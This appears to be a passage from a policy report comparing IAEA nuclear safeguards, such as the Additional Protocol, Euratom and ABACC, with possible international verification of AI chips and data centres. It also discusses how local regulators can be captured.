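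*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. The counterpart to the itemised stock list that nuclear plants submit would be a confidential "hardware inventory report" covering a data centre's chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates this as having low feasibility for now, because it would need a central authority with the power to demand it. That is a fair judgement of reporting to an international body, but states could collect the same lists without a new institution. Malaysia or Singapore could order operators to file them under domestic law and decide later whom to show them to.

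Inspectors would learn much less from a perfect count of chips than from a perfect count of plutonium, because a chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its rack, while plutonium has to leave its store to be used in a bomb. Counting chips is an almost complete check on compliance with a rule against smuggling. It cannot detect violations of a rule like the American one on remote access, which happen without any chip moving.

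An inspector could partly fill this gap by drawing up a balance of chip-hours. In a 30-day month, 24,150 chips offer 24,150 × 720, or about 17.39 million chip-hours. If the operator billed customers for 15.2 million and logged 1.9 million as idle or under repair, about 288,000 would be missing, equal to 400 chips running all month for an unrecorded user. But an operator could record those hours as idle. To test that, the inspector would need an independent reading, such as power use, and would still not know what customers had done with the 15.2 million hours they paid for. The method does not work for models themselves, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place.

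### Regional inspectors

In Europe and in part of South America, a regional body stands between the state and the IAEA. The European body, Euratom, is the older one. Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, describes it in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). Its safeguards date from 1958, and their origin resembles the situation in today's chip trade. The United States was then the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, and it required buyers to keep what it sold traceable and in civilian use. European governments set up a common inspectorate largely so that they could keep importing. Some also wanted to make sure that Germany did not build a bomb.

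Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, not for the member states. Operators report directly to the Commission, and their governments have no right to intervene. Inspectors may enter all relevant places and see all relevant data at any time. If someone refuses them access, the president of the EU's Court of Justice must rule within three days, whereas IAEA inspectors have no court to turn to. The Commission can also penalise operators directly, up to taking away their nuclear material, while the IAEA deals with governments.

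Under an agreement of 1973, the Commission gathers the operators' reports, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA monthly updates. Sharing the inspections proved harder. At plants with less sensitive uranium, IAEA inspectors were supposed to observe Euratom's inspectors, which took an equal number of people from each organisation. At plutonium and enrichment plants, the two formed joint teams. These arrangements routinely duplicated work and added unnecessary cost. In 1992 the two organisations adopted a *New Partnership Approach* based on "one job, one person", with shared instruments, laboratories and training. Each carries out quality checks so that it can still reach its own conclusion.

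Some friction remains between the IAEA and Euratom. The IAEA may give only 24 to 48 hours' notice of certain random inspections that Euratom must attend, so Euratom keeps inspectors on standby. The IAEA has also moved towards assessing each country as a whole, while Euratom's powers mainly concern operators. Lawyers still disagree about how the two approaches fit together. The "one person" principle was meant to save work, but Mildenstein thinks sending an IAEA inspector without Euratom would be legally complex.

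In the 1980s, the rivals Argentina and Brazil both ran nuclear programmes outside full international safeguards, and each worried about what the other was doing. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It has a small permanent staff, borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear authorities, and sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. A four-party agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1994, provides for the two agencies to coordinate their visits but reach separate conclusions.

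In the best-known dispute, Brazil hid the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende behind panels to protect their design, and in 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. After months of talks, the inspectors accepted a better view of the pipes and valves around the machines instead. INFCIRC/153 already allows something similar. Under paragraph 46, a state can ask for a special balance area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without seeing the process. A data centre operator could propose the same for a hall that holds a customer's proprietary equipment.

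Euratom's design is harder to copy than ABACC's, because it depends on a court and a treaty that override national governments. ABACC's needs only two countries with a reason to watch each other, which Argentina and Brazil had because each feared the other would build a bomb. In the Megaspeed case, officials from Singapore and Malaysia could have inspected in each other's country and compared the buyer's paperwork with the servers. But those two countries' rivalry is over data centre investment, and it isn't obvious that either would gain much from exposing violations in the other.

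### Correct but incomplete

Iraq passed its nuclear inspections while running a secret weapons programme. Its safeguards agreement was based on INFCIRC/153. Inspectors visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the material it had declared, including highly enriched fuel for research reactors. They found the fuel where Iraq said it was, even in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

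After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large programme that Iraq had never declared. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with centrifuges and with electromagnetic separators, which most experts thought obsolete, and it had a separate site for designing the weapon. Some of the undeclared work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter because the buildings weren't strategic points. In 1990 Iraq had also begun a crash effort to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel before the next inspection could reveal that the fuel was missing, but the war stopped it.

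The inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was *correct*, meaning that the listed material was present in the stated amounts, but had not established whether it was *complete*, meaning that it left nothing out. A material balance tests correctness well but cannot test completeness directly, because material that was never recorded doesn't show up as missing.

The IAEA already had a legal basis for looking beyond what a state declared. Paragraph 2 gives it the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, and paragraph 73 allows *special inspections* at other places when the state's information is inadequate. But the IAEA has to consult the state first and normally needs its agreement on access, and Mildenstein notes that governments resisted these inspections so strongly that the IAEA rarely used them. According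 to the IAEA (2013), its governing board reaffirmed the right between 1991 and 1993 and asked the agency to verify that states' declarations were both correct and complete. New rules from 1997 gave the agency wider access to help it verify completeness.

Careful checking of declared material can sometimes expose what a state has left out. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times over a longer period, which suggested that there was more plutonium than it had declared. The inspectors were lucky that the hidden work had left traces in the declared material. Iraq, by contrast, kept the uranium and buildings for its separators apart from the material under inspection.

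Strong local inspectors can miss things too. Mildenstein describes a case in an EU country where IAEA inspectors, using their wider access, found nuclear material that was missing from the accounts and poorly stored on the site. The operator had recorded it as used up, discarded or turned to waste. The Commission issued a warning in 2021. This was probably bad bookkeeping rather than diversion, but a write-off balances the accounts whether or not it is true. A data centre could similarly write off working chips as scrap, so an inspector would want to see the broken ones.

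The IAEA now words its annual findings to separate the two questions. For 2024 it concluded that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For 61 others that had also accepted the wider access, it could say this only of *declared* material. In June 2026 the first figure was still 75, according to the European Union (2026), which counted 63 states whose evaluation was continuing. The IAEA (2025) says it can no longer draw a conclusion about a smaller group of states, which have an old exemption for countries with little nuclear material. The exemption suspends both their initial report and routine inspections. Exempting small data centres from reporting would save work, but inspectors would likewise be unable to draw a conclusion if someone filled many small sites with chips.

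Questions about undeclared nuclear work can stay unresolved for decades. In June 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It could not determine whether that material was still outside safeguards.

Because very few companies can make advanced chips, rule-makers can check a state's declarations against the manufacturers' sales records, which the state did not write. They lack this advantage with uranium, which a country can mine at home. If Nvidia's records showed 30,000 chips delivered to a country whose operators had declared 25,000 in total, officials would know that 5,000 were missing from the declarations, though not where to look. Nvidia's records would not cover other manufacturers' chips, so a country could account for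 every Nvidia chip on its territory and still run an undeclared data centre on Huawei chips.

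## What did the Additional Protocol add, and what would an AI version need?

The inspectors in Iraq could check the material Iraq had listed but had few means of finding what it had left out. To address this, the IAEA's governing board approved the model *Additional Protocol* (INFCIRC/540) in May 1997. A state can choose whether to add the Protocol to its safeguards agreement, but must legally comply once it brings the Protocol into force. The text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

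### Wider declarations

The older agreement requires a state to report its nuclear material, and the Protocol also requires it to describe the industry around that material. Article 2 requires a map of each nuclear site, with a general description of every building and its use. The state must list its uranium mines, the factories that make specialised parts such as centrifuge rotor tubes, and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, including research that involves no nuclear material. It must also give its nuclear plans for the next ten years. The first declaration is due within 180 days, with updates due by 15 May each year.

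A state must also report its exports of listed equipment every quarter, including where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the details, so a false account from one government may not match the other's.

The duty is weaker for private research. A state must declare research that it funds, authorises or controls. For research that companies carry out independently, the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to provide information, and only about the most sensitive steps, such as enrichment.

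### Visits, samples and secrets

The Protocol gives inspectors *complementary access*, the right to visit places to check that a declaration is complete. They must normally give 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there, two hours is enough, and in exceptional cases they can give less. They may ask to see any place on the site, whereas routine inspections under the older agreement cover only the agreed strategic points.

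This does not give the IAEA a right to search the country. It may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Away from nuclear sites and declared material, it usually needs a specific question or inconsistency to resolve, and it normally has to let the state explain first. It must request access in writing and give reasons.

The IAEA can, however, name any location in the country for *environmental sampling*. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, or collect soil and water, and laboratories search the samples for microscopic particles. Enrichment plants release uranium particles whose composition shows how far the uranium was enriched, and these particles can remain after the equipment has gone. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to let inspectors sample at an adjacent location. Article 9 also provides for sampling across wide areas to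 look for unknown sites, but only once the board has approved the method.

A state can ask for *managed access* to protect commercial secrets, or information that would help others build weapons. Its officials might cover a control panel or lead inspectors along an agreed route. But these arrangements must still let the IAEA give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is happening at the site.

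If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can draw the *broader conclusion* that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This can take years. Morocco's Protocol came into force in April 2011, but the IAEA did not draw the conclusion for Morocco until its findings for 2024. The conclusion also relies on judgement, because nobody can inspect every building in a country.

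### Who has accepted it

At the end of 2025, 144 states and Euratom had a Protocol in force. Another 12 had signed one but not brought it into force, including Malaysia, which signed in November 2005, and Iran. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria had not signed. The UAE and Singapore, which host American AI chips, have each had a Protocol in force for more than 15 years.

Brazil opposes making the Additional Protocol, a voluntary measure, the standard for safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further obligations of this kind until the nuclear-armed states made progress on disarmament. Those states have Protocols too, but each chooses which measures to accept.

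The old exemption for countries with little nuclear material comes from the original *small quantities protocol*. The IAEA's board judged that version a weakness in 2005 and replaced it with a stricter text, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that 15 states still had the original after 2024. Saudi Arabia gave up its own small quantities protocol in 2024, which brought it under full ordinary safeguards but without the wider access of the Additional Protocol.

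### South Korea and Iran

South Korea's Protocol took effect on 19 February 2004, so its first declaration was due by 17 August. That month, the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without reporting it. They had produced about 0.2 grams, enriched to an average of 10%, so it contained less than a millionth of a significant quantity of uranium-235. South Korea also acknowledged that researchers had separated a little plutonium in 1982.

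The government said the scientists had done the enrichment without its knowledge. If so, the duty to declare research led officials to ask questions they had not asked before. The prospect of environmental sampling probably helped too, because sampling might have exposed the work anyway. The board expressed serious concern but took no further action, and in 2008 the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for South Korea.

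Iran signed a Protocol in December 2003 and followed it voluntarily until early 2006. It applied the Protocol again from January 2016 under the nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, this time provisionally, which Article 17 allows before a Protocol comes into force. In January 2020 inspectors asked to take samples at two undeclared locations, and Iran refused for about seven months. When the inspectors got in, they found uranium particles at both locations, which contributed to the IAEA's later finding that Iran had run an undeclared programme.

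On 15 February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the Protocol on 23 February, according to ABC 17 News. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Iran's parliament had ordered this after almost three years of renewed American sanctions. Inspectors lost the extra declarations and visits at eight days' notice, though Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement still applied.

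The IAEA then stopped all verification in Iran when Israel attacked in June 2025. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit, but the IAEA (2025) said that restoring full inspections needed more engagement. At the start of 2026, Iran had signed the Protocol, but it had never come into force.

The two cases suggest that the Protocol works well in a country that wants a clean record, and can reveal a lot even in one that resists. But it cannot keep a reluctant state in the system. A host state that made similar promises about AI chips under a political deal could also withdraw them if the deal collapsed.

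### An AI version, piece by piece

Researchers have worked out many of the parts an AI version would need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways of detecting forbidden data centres and training runs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, examines which agreements states could verify today and which after five years of serious work. The table combines ideas from both publications and from Krawec with the Protocol's provisions.

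| Additional Protocol | AI counterpart | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Map and description of each nuclear site | List of data centres with their owners, chips and links to other sites | Host states could order it under domestic law |
| Quarterly export reports | Chip shipments by serial number, which the importing state confirms | Sellers and customs offices hold much of the data |
| Ten-year plans | Power contracts and applications for grid connections | Electricity companies hold the data |
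| Visits at 24 or two hours' notice | Visits to count chips and check monitoring equipment | Possible now if the host agrees |
| Environmental samples | Satellite images, energy data and secure logs of computing | Images and energy data exist; secure logs need development |
| Managed access | Tests that reveal a result but not the model or customer data | Needs several more years of work |
| Broader conclusion | Annual finding on undeclared data centres and computing | No agreed standard of evidence |

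The Protocol's schedule for declaring exports would be too slow for chips. States have 60 days after the end of each quarter to report that quarter's exports, so the IAEA may not learn of a shipment on 1 January until 30 May. In those five months, about 757 H200s could repeat DeepSeek's final training run for V3. Monthly reports would be safer and fairly cheap, because sellers already record where they send their servers.

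Power contracts would give inspectors an earlier warning. A developer often has to arrange a grid connection years before its chips arrive, and the electricity company has no obvious reason to hide the arrangement. Inspectors could compare the contracted power with the declared chips. If a site declared 10,000 H200s, which need roughly 13 megawatts, but had contracted for 60 megawatts, inspectors could ask why. The owner might simply be planning to expand.

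The list would also have to include small sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train models across many such sites with little loss of efficiency.

**Short-notice visits.** Inspections at two hours' notice would work well for finding chips, but not for finding out what they are doing. To hide 758 H200s, an operator would have to disconnect about 95 servers, each weighing well over 100 kilograms, and remove them from the building, but it could stop a forbidden training run in seconds. An enrichment plant leaves particles behind, whereas a training run leaves no reliable evidence for inspectors unless trustworthy equipment recorded it.

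Wasil and colleagues therefore want inspectors to examine the chips' activity logs as well as their serial numbers, and to look for signs of tampering. They also consider stationing inspectors permanently at some sites. They suggest copying the Chemical Weapons Convention's *challenge inspections*, which a member state can demand at short notice if it suspects another of cheating. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, so the right to do so may lead to less checking than its existence suggests.

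**Undeclared sites.** Data centres give off heat and draw a lot of power, so satellites and electricity data can help to find them. Wasil and colleagues count both among the methods governments could use without the suspected country's consent. They also say a country could evade these methods by building underground, releasing heat into a large body of water, or placing the data centre inside a power plant. Five thousand H200s need about 7 megawatts, which a factory could plausibly use, but 100,000 need about 130 megawatts, which is much harder to attribute to something else.

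Whistleblowers may be better at revealing the smaller sites. Wasil and colleagues propose rewarding and protecting them, and cite an American programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties in securities cases. In one case, three people shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which had paid $415 million to settle in 2016. But an engineer at a secret government data centre would run far greater risks than a banker in New York, and an inspectorate would need a way to get that person out of the country.

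Krawec's most practical proposal is a public database modelled on the IAEA's, which collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to correct. She rates this highly feasible because researchers could build one without asking any government or company. She rates voluntary reporting by AI developers moderately feasible, since it depends on their goodwill. Such a database could plausibly find real leads, since the allegation about Alibaba's use of chips in Johor reached the public through a newspaper. It would work less well in countries without a free press.

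**Managed access.** An AI inspector could damage a company far more than someone who glimpses a centrifuge, because a copy of a model's weights is a copy of the product. The machines may also hold customers' medical or military data. If a visit is only to count chips, the operator can keep inspectors away from screens and network ports. Checking how a company trained a model is harder, because the evidence is the code and data it wants to protect.

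Harack and colleagues propose a way around this:

1. Verified equipment in the data centre produces a short code, called a *cryptographic commitment*, from the data that passes through it. The code does not reveal the data, but the owner cannot later substitute different data without producing a mismatch.
2. The owner later takes the real data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and inspected together.
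3. Computers there confirm that the data match the earlier code.
4. They run the inspectors' tests on the data, and only the results leave the building.

The first step creates the trace that computing does not naturally leave. Some current chips can already produce such codes through confidential computing. The alternative is to add new devices to the network, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and deploy these in as little as several months. New features on the chips would take several years to become common. The neutral data centre does not exist yet, and it would have to withstand the world's best government hackers because it would hold several countries' secrets.

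### How soon?

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think states can already verify agreements to pool chips or money for a common project. They are much more pessimistic about AI in weapons, where inspection would reveal too much. Wasil and colleagues treat satellites, customs records and financial data as a starting point and tracking devices on chips as a long-term goal, though they give no single date.

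The institutions for an AI version may take longer to build than the technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines an International AI Agency growing in phases out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, with trial inspections of data centres in the last phase. He says building it and the institutions around it may take "years or decades". The Additional Protocol's history supports that timeline. The United States signed in June 1998 but brought its Protocol into force only in January 2009, although it had helped to design the system and could keep inspectors away from sensitive sites.

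Others doubt there is that much time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide chip registry and limits on chip production, and warns that the chance to act may pass within a few years. It acknowledges that some of the hardware its proposals need is not ready. On either view, a rule-maker that wants checks before 2030 would have to begin with declarations, export records and ordinary visits, which mostly concern where the chips are.

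### Certifying countries instead of data centres

An international body could also assess the governments that regulate data centres, rather than the data centres themselves. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify jurisdictions that adopt and enforce them. Member states could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

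Belfield places certification at one end of a range and his own proposed agency nearer the other, because the agency would monitor companies and large groups of chips directly. Certification relies much more on the host state. The international staff could be small, companies would show their secrets only to their own government, and each country could write rules that suited its legal system. Certification is modelled on the bodies that oversee national regulators in aviation, shipping and finance.

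However, a certificate would be weak evidence about any particular data centre. One laboratory could deceive competent officials in a country with good laws, as South Korea's government says happened there. The proposed import ban has also become harder to apply since 2023. So many companies now use AI to write software, design products and answer customers that officials would struggle to find goods made without it. A ban on everything made with any use of AI would stop most trade with an uncertified country, while a narrower ban would require customs officers to know how a manufacturer had used AI.

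Restricting chips would be simpler than restricting AI-assisted goods, because chips are easier to identify at a border and few companies make the most advanced ones. Belfield's *Secure Chips Agreement* would let countries import these chips only if the agency he proposes had certified their AI rules. But members would have no leverage over a country that makes its own chips. The agency would also find it hard to refuse certification to the United States, because it would need US cooperation to withhold chips from anyone else.

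### Limits of the nuclear comparison

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, endorsed the idea of an IAEA for AI. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, replied that AI and nuclear technology are very different. Belfield answers that a finished model may be intangible, but training one takes huge amounts of equipment and energy, which inspectors can monitor much as they monitor enrichment. Chips may even be easier to monitor than uranium. He counts one to three companies for many steps in making AI chips, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods.

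That answer works for training the largest models but not for what happens afterwards. Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be copied almost for free by anyone who has them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, stresses that people can download published models, remove their safeguards and run smaller ones on their own computers. He cites an experiment in which researchers removed a commercial model's safeguards with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Data centre inspectors would not notice a job that small. Gomes still favours an IAEA-like body, built around chips that can prove what they are running, but he recognises that existing chips would be a problem for years.

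Inspectors can also tell peaceful from dangerous uses more easily with uranium than with AI chips. Most reactors use uranium enriched to no more than 5%, while a weapon typically needs about 90%, so highly enriched uranium in a country with no use for it is a warning sign. An H200 chip used to recommend videos is identical to one used to train a model to attack computer networks. AI thresholds would also need more frequent updates. The IAEA has used 8 kg as its significant quantity of plutonium for decades, but developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore suggest that an expert panel should regularly lower the computing limit.

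Private companies hold most of the important secrets in AI, whereas governments ran or closely licensed much of the nuclear industry. An AI protocol that copied Article 2 would therefore apply its weakest duty, to make "every reasonable effort", to the research that mattered most. Host states would need laws that required companies to report to them. Even then, an Emirati or Malaysian official may be unable to get records that an American cloud company keeps at its headquarters.

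AI also lacks a bargain like the one behind nuclear safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear-armed states would negotiate on disarmament. CyberScoop reports that many countries still value the practical help, which ranges from radiotherapy to building power stations. In the same article, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a similar exchange in which countries that accept oversight would get easier access to very capable models. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which he discussed with Lawfare, borrows from the American offer of nuclear technology in the 1950s.

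The Gulf agreements already resemble this exchange, with chips in return for security promises, but they bind only the side that receives the chips. According to 2025 figures cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China has about 15%. If both countries could choose which measures to accept, as the nuclear-armed states do, the protocol would be optional for about 90% of the computing power it was meant to cover.

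Taiwan would need a special arrangement too, because it makes most of the advanced chips and is not a member of the United Nations. The IAEA provides a precedent, since it applies the Protocol's measures in Taiwan while treating its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental.

### Is the IAEA itself a success?

Akash Wasil, a researcher on AI and national security, draws on case studies that he and others published in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) in his paper *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024). He accepts that inspectors provide valuable information, but argues that an inspectorate needs powerful states to create it and make it effective. Governments founded the IAEA after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger of nuclear weapons plain, whereas experts still disagree about how and when AI might cause a catastrophe.

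Wasil concludes from his cases that compliance rises and falls with politics. After the IAEA established that Iran had broken its obligations, sanctions and negotiations led to the nuclear deal, but the United States left it in 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action at the United Nations. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, no official OPCW investigation followed. Wasil also concludes that an AI agreement should aim to buy time for safety research rather than to last for ever.

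Events in Iran have since strengthened his case. In 2024 he wrote that other countries were still keeping the deal alive. By November 2025, military force had done what inspections and diplomacy had not, and the earlier UN resolutions against Iran were back in effect, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025).

Belfield replies that governments already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security. He adds that testing new models will produce better evidence of the danger. He disputes Watson's claim that the IAEA model has "already failed", saying that most assessments credit the agency with real success in building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Both views can be right, because detecting a violation and stopping it are separate tasks. The inspectors found the uranium particles in Iran, but the politics that followed failed, and a better inspectorate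 would not have kept the United States in the deal.

*Who watches the watchers*, an essay on the history of arms control, warns that treaties with many members have tended to provide more consultation but weaker inspection. The Additional Protocol is a partial counterexample, since 144 states have accepted visits that their original agreements did not allow. Its inspection terms stayed strong partly because the most reluctant states could stay out.

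Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, supports an IAEA for AI but thinks it would not be enough. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025), he expects that inspectors could track the ten largest data centres but would find it much harder to track the top thousand. He is more concerned about *breakout time*, the interval between a decision to break the rules and the dangerous result. The Iran deal aimed to keep this at about a year, which left time to negotiate. He thinks some important changes in AI, such as switching off a safety feature that was slowing down automated research, might take hours or even seconds. A visit at two hours' notice could come too late, even if the host state cooperated fully.

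## When is a local enforcer more capable, and when is it captured?

Assuming a host will cooperate fully is optimistic, because being close enough to the business to know it well usually means having a stake in it. An enforcer is *captured* when it serves the interests of those it is meant to police. This can happen without bribery, since a government that goes easy on a large investor may sincerely think it is doing its job.

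### Why useful enforcers are hard to control

Abbott and Snidal, who helped develop the regulator-intermediary-target model, argue with Genschel and Zangl in *Competence versus control* that power is a more fundamental problem in delegation than information. Economists usually focus on information, because an agent knows more than its principal and can exploit the difference. A competent intermediary also has expertise, credibility, legitimacy or operational capacity that the "governor" (here, the rule-maker) needs, which gives the intermediary leverage. Tight control reduces that leverage but also limits what the intermediary can do. The four political scientists call this trade-off the *governor's dilemma*.

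Suppose BIS learned that a host state had deliberately ignored a violation. It would still be hard to decide how to respond if American cloud companies had invested billions of dollars there and no neighbouring country had spare electricity. BIS could demand a say in every inspection, but local officials would then work more slowly and look like American agents to their own public, and some companies that now talk to those officials would stop.

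Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) analysed the information problem using a model with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent does the work, the supervisor learns something about how well it was done, and the principal relies on the supervisor's report. If the supervisor and the agent cannot make secret deals, paying the supervisor a fixed salary is enough to get an honest report, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying.

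A supervisor can be captured when the agent can make *hidden transfers* to it, meaning payments or favours that the principal can't observe. Tirole's example is a production engineer who checks a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces. If faults reduce what the principal pays, the engineer and worker can report fewer faults and share the extra money. When the principal has no other evidence of quality, the reports are worthless and the principal would do better not to hire the engineer. If the principal can observe some result that depends on quality, it can make the engineer useful by tying the engineer's pay to that result.

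Tirole adds that long relationships make collusion easier, which may be why some governments rotate their officials. A data centre operator and a customer with a ten-year lease have a long relationship, and the operator can't be rotated. The customer also doesn't need to make a hidden payment to keep the operator from reporting it, because it already pays rent, lawfully, for as long as the operator stays quiet.

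The view that interest groups dominate small governments more easily than large ones goes back to James Madison and the Federalist Papers. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000), in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, examined it with a model of elections in which informed voters judge policies, uninformed voters respond to campaign spending, and the rich fund a lobby. In the model, capture is the same at both levels if districts are identical, voters are as well informed about local politics as national politics, and the rich are as well organised locally as nationally. Local capture is worse if the national media keep voters better informed about national politics. But it can be milder where local elections are hard to predict, because the lobby then has less reason to spend money on the favourite. Bardhan and Mookherjee conclude that theory alone cannot settle which level of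 government is more prone to capture.

In their model, the people harmed by capture can vote, but most people harmed by a failure of export controls can't vote in the country that enforces them, as with Americans when the enforcer is Malaysia. A Malaysian minister who protects a tenant with Chinese customers may therefore be representing Malaysian voters well while failing BIS completely.

### A worked example

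Some invented numbers show how much bias a rule-maker could tolerate. A distant regulator inspects 10% of sites and finds 80% of the violations there, so it catches 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of all violations. A host sees 90% of sites and finds 80% of the violations there, or 72% of the total, but reports only a share *r* of what it finds. The host does better when:

0.72 × r > 0.08, which means r > 0.111

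The host could therefore hide almost eight of every nine violations it found and still be more useful than the distant regulator. This is a strong argument for delegation if *r* is the same for every violation, but *r* probably varies.

At the earlier illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, a chip brings in $26,280 a year. Suppose that 30% of this is profit, and that an operator pays $300 million if the distant regulator discovers a violation that the operator chose not to report. With an 8% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $24 million. The operator is then better off reporting a customer with 1,000 chips, who is worth about $7.9 million a year in profit, but not one with 50,000 chips, who is worth about $394 million.

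Real hosts have other motives, including pride in their work and fear of scandal, so *r* falls gradually in the table. The table assumes 100 violations, most of them small.

| Chips the customer uses | Violations | Yearly revenue at stake in each | Share the host reports (r) | Host reports | Distant regulator catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | $26 million | 80% | 46.1 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 15 | $131 million | 40% | 4.3 | 1.2 |
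| 50,000 | 5 | $1.3 billion | 5% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All sizes | 100 | | 70% on average | 50.6 | 8.0 |

The host reports 51 violations, six times as many as the distant regulator catches, which would look excellent in an annual report. The host is also ahead when violations are measured in chips, by 19% to 8%. But it reports fewer than half as many of the largest violations as the regulator catches. These involve customers with enough computing power to train the most capable models, who are probably the main reason the rule exists.

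The host's silence about a large site is also almost no evidence of compliance. Suppose a rule-maker thinks there is a 20% chance of a violation at a site with 50,000 chips. If the host reported 80% of what it found, hearing nothing would reduce that chance to 9.6%. With *r* at 5%, hearing nothing reduces it only to 19.4%. A visit by the distant regulator that found nothing would reduce it to 4.8%. A rule-maker might therefore rely on the host for small sites and use its own few inspections on the largest, if it knows which sites those are.

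### Local knowledge in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, in western India, tested how much local officials know about which factories to inspect. The state's Pollution Control Board can close a dirty factory or cut off its utilities, but it has too few qualified inspectors. It has long chosen for itself which plants to visit, and officials could use this freedom to spare their friends.

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board on 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. They randomly assigned 481 to extra inspections and kept the other 479 as a comparison group. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, each plant in the first group was certain to be inspected in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another inspection in each of the next three, or about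 three inspections a year on average. Officials carried out the extra inspections but could not choose which plants to visit.

Inspections more than doubled, but compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose. Duflo and colleagues used these results to estimate how the board picks its targets. When the board made its own choices, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times a year. In the researchers' simulations, targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

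The threefold figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, and it compares targeted visits with random ones, not local officials with distant ones. A foreign agency with Nvidia's sales records and good satellite images could also target its visits. Duflo and colleagues also judged the board's information on pollution to be poor, perhaps partly because the private auditors that plants hired had a record of false readings.

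The experiment is still good evidence that officials with discretion may use it well. But Gujarat's officials and their families live with Gujarat's pollution, so they have a personal reason to act against the worst plants. A Malaysian official has no comparable reason to act against a company that trains models for use against somebody else.

### Ireland and the technology companies

Ireland has been in roughly that position since May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect. If a company operates across the EU, the regulator in the country of its main European establishment leads any case against it. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland. The Data Protection Commission in Dublin therefore leads cases on behalf of hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of them outside Ireland.

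Ireland has a lot of money at stake. *More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026), an analysis for the country's budget watchdog, estimates that three corporate groups paid 46% of Ireland's corporation tax in 2024, or about €13 billion. Two of them, both technology companies, paid nearly €11 billion of that. The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026) identifies the technology companies as Apple and Microsoft and the third group as the drug company Eli Lilly.

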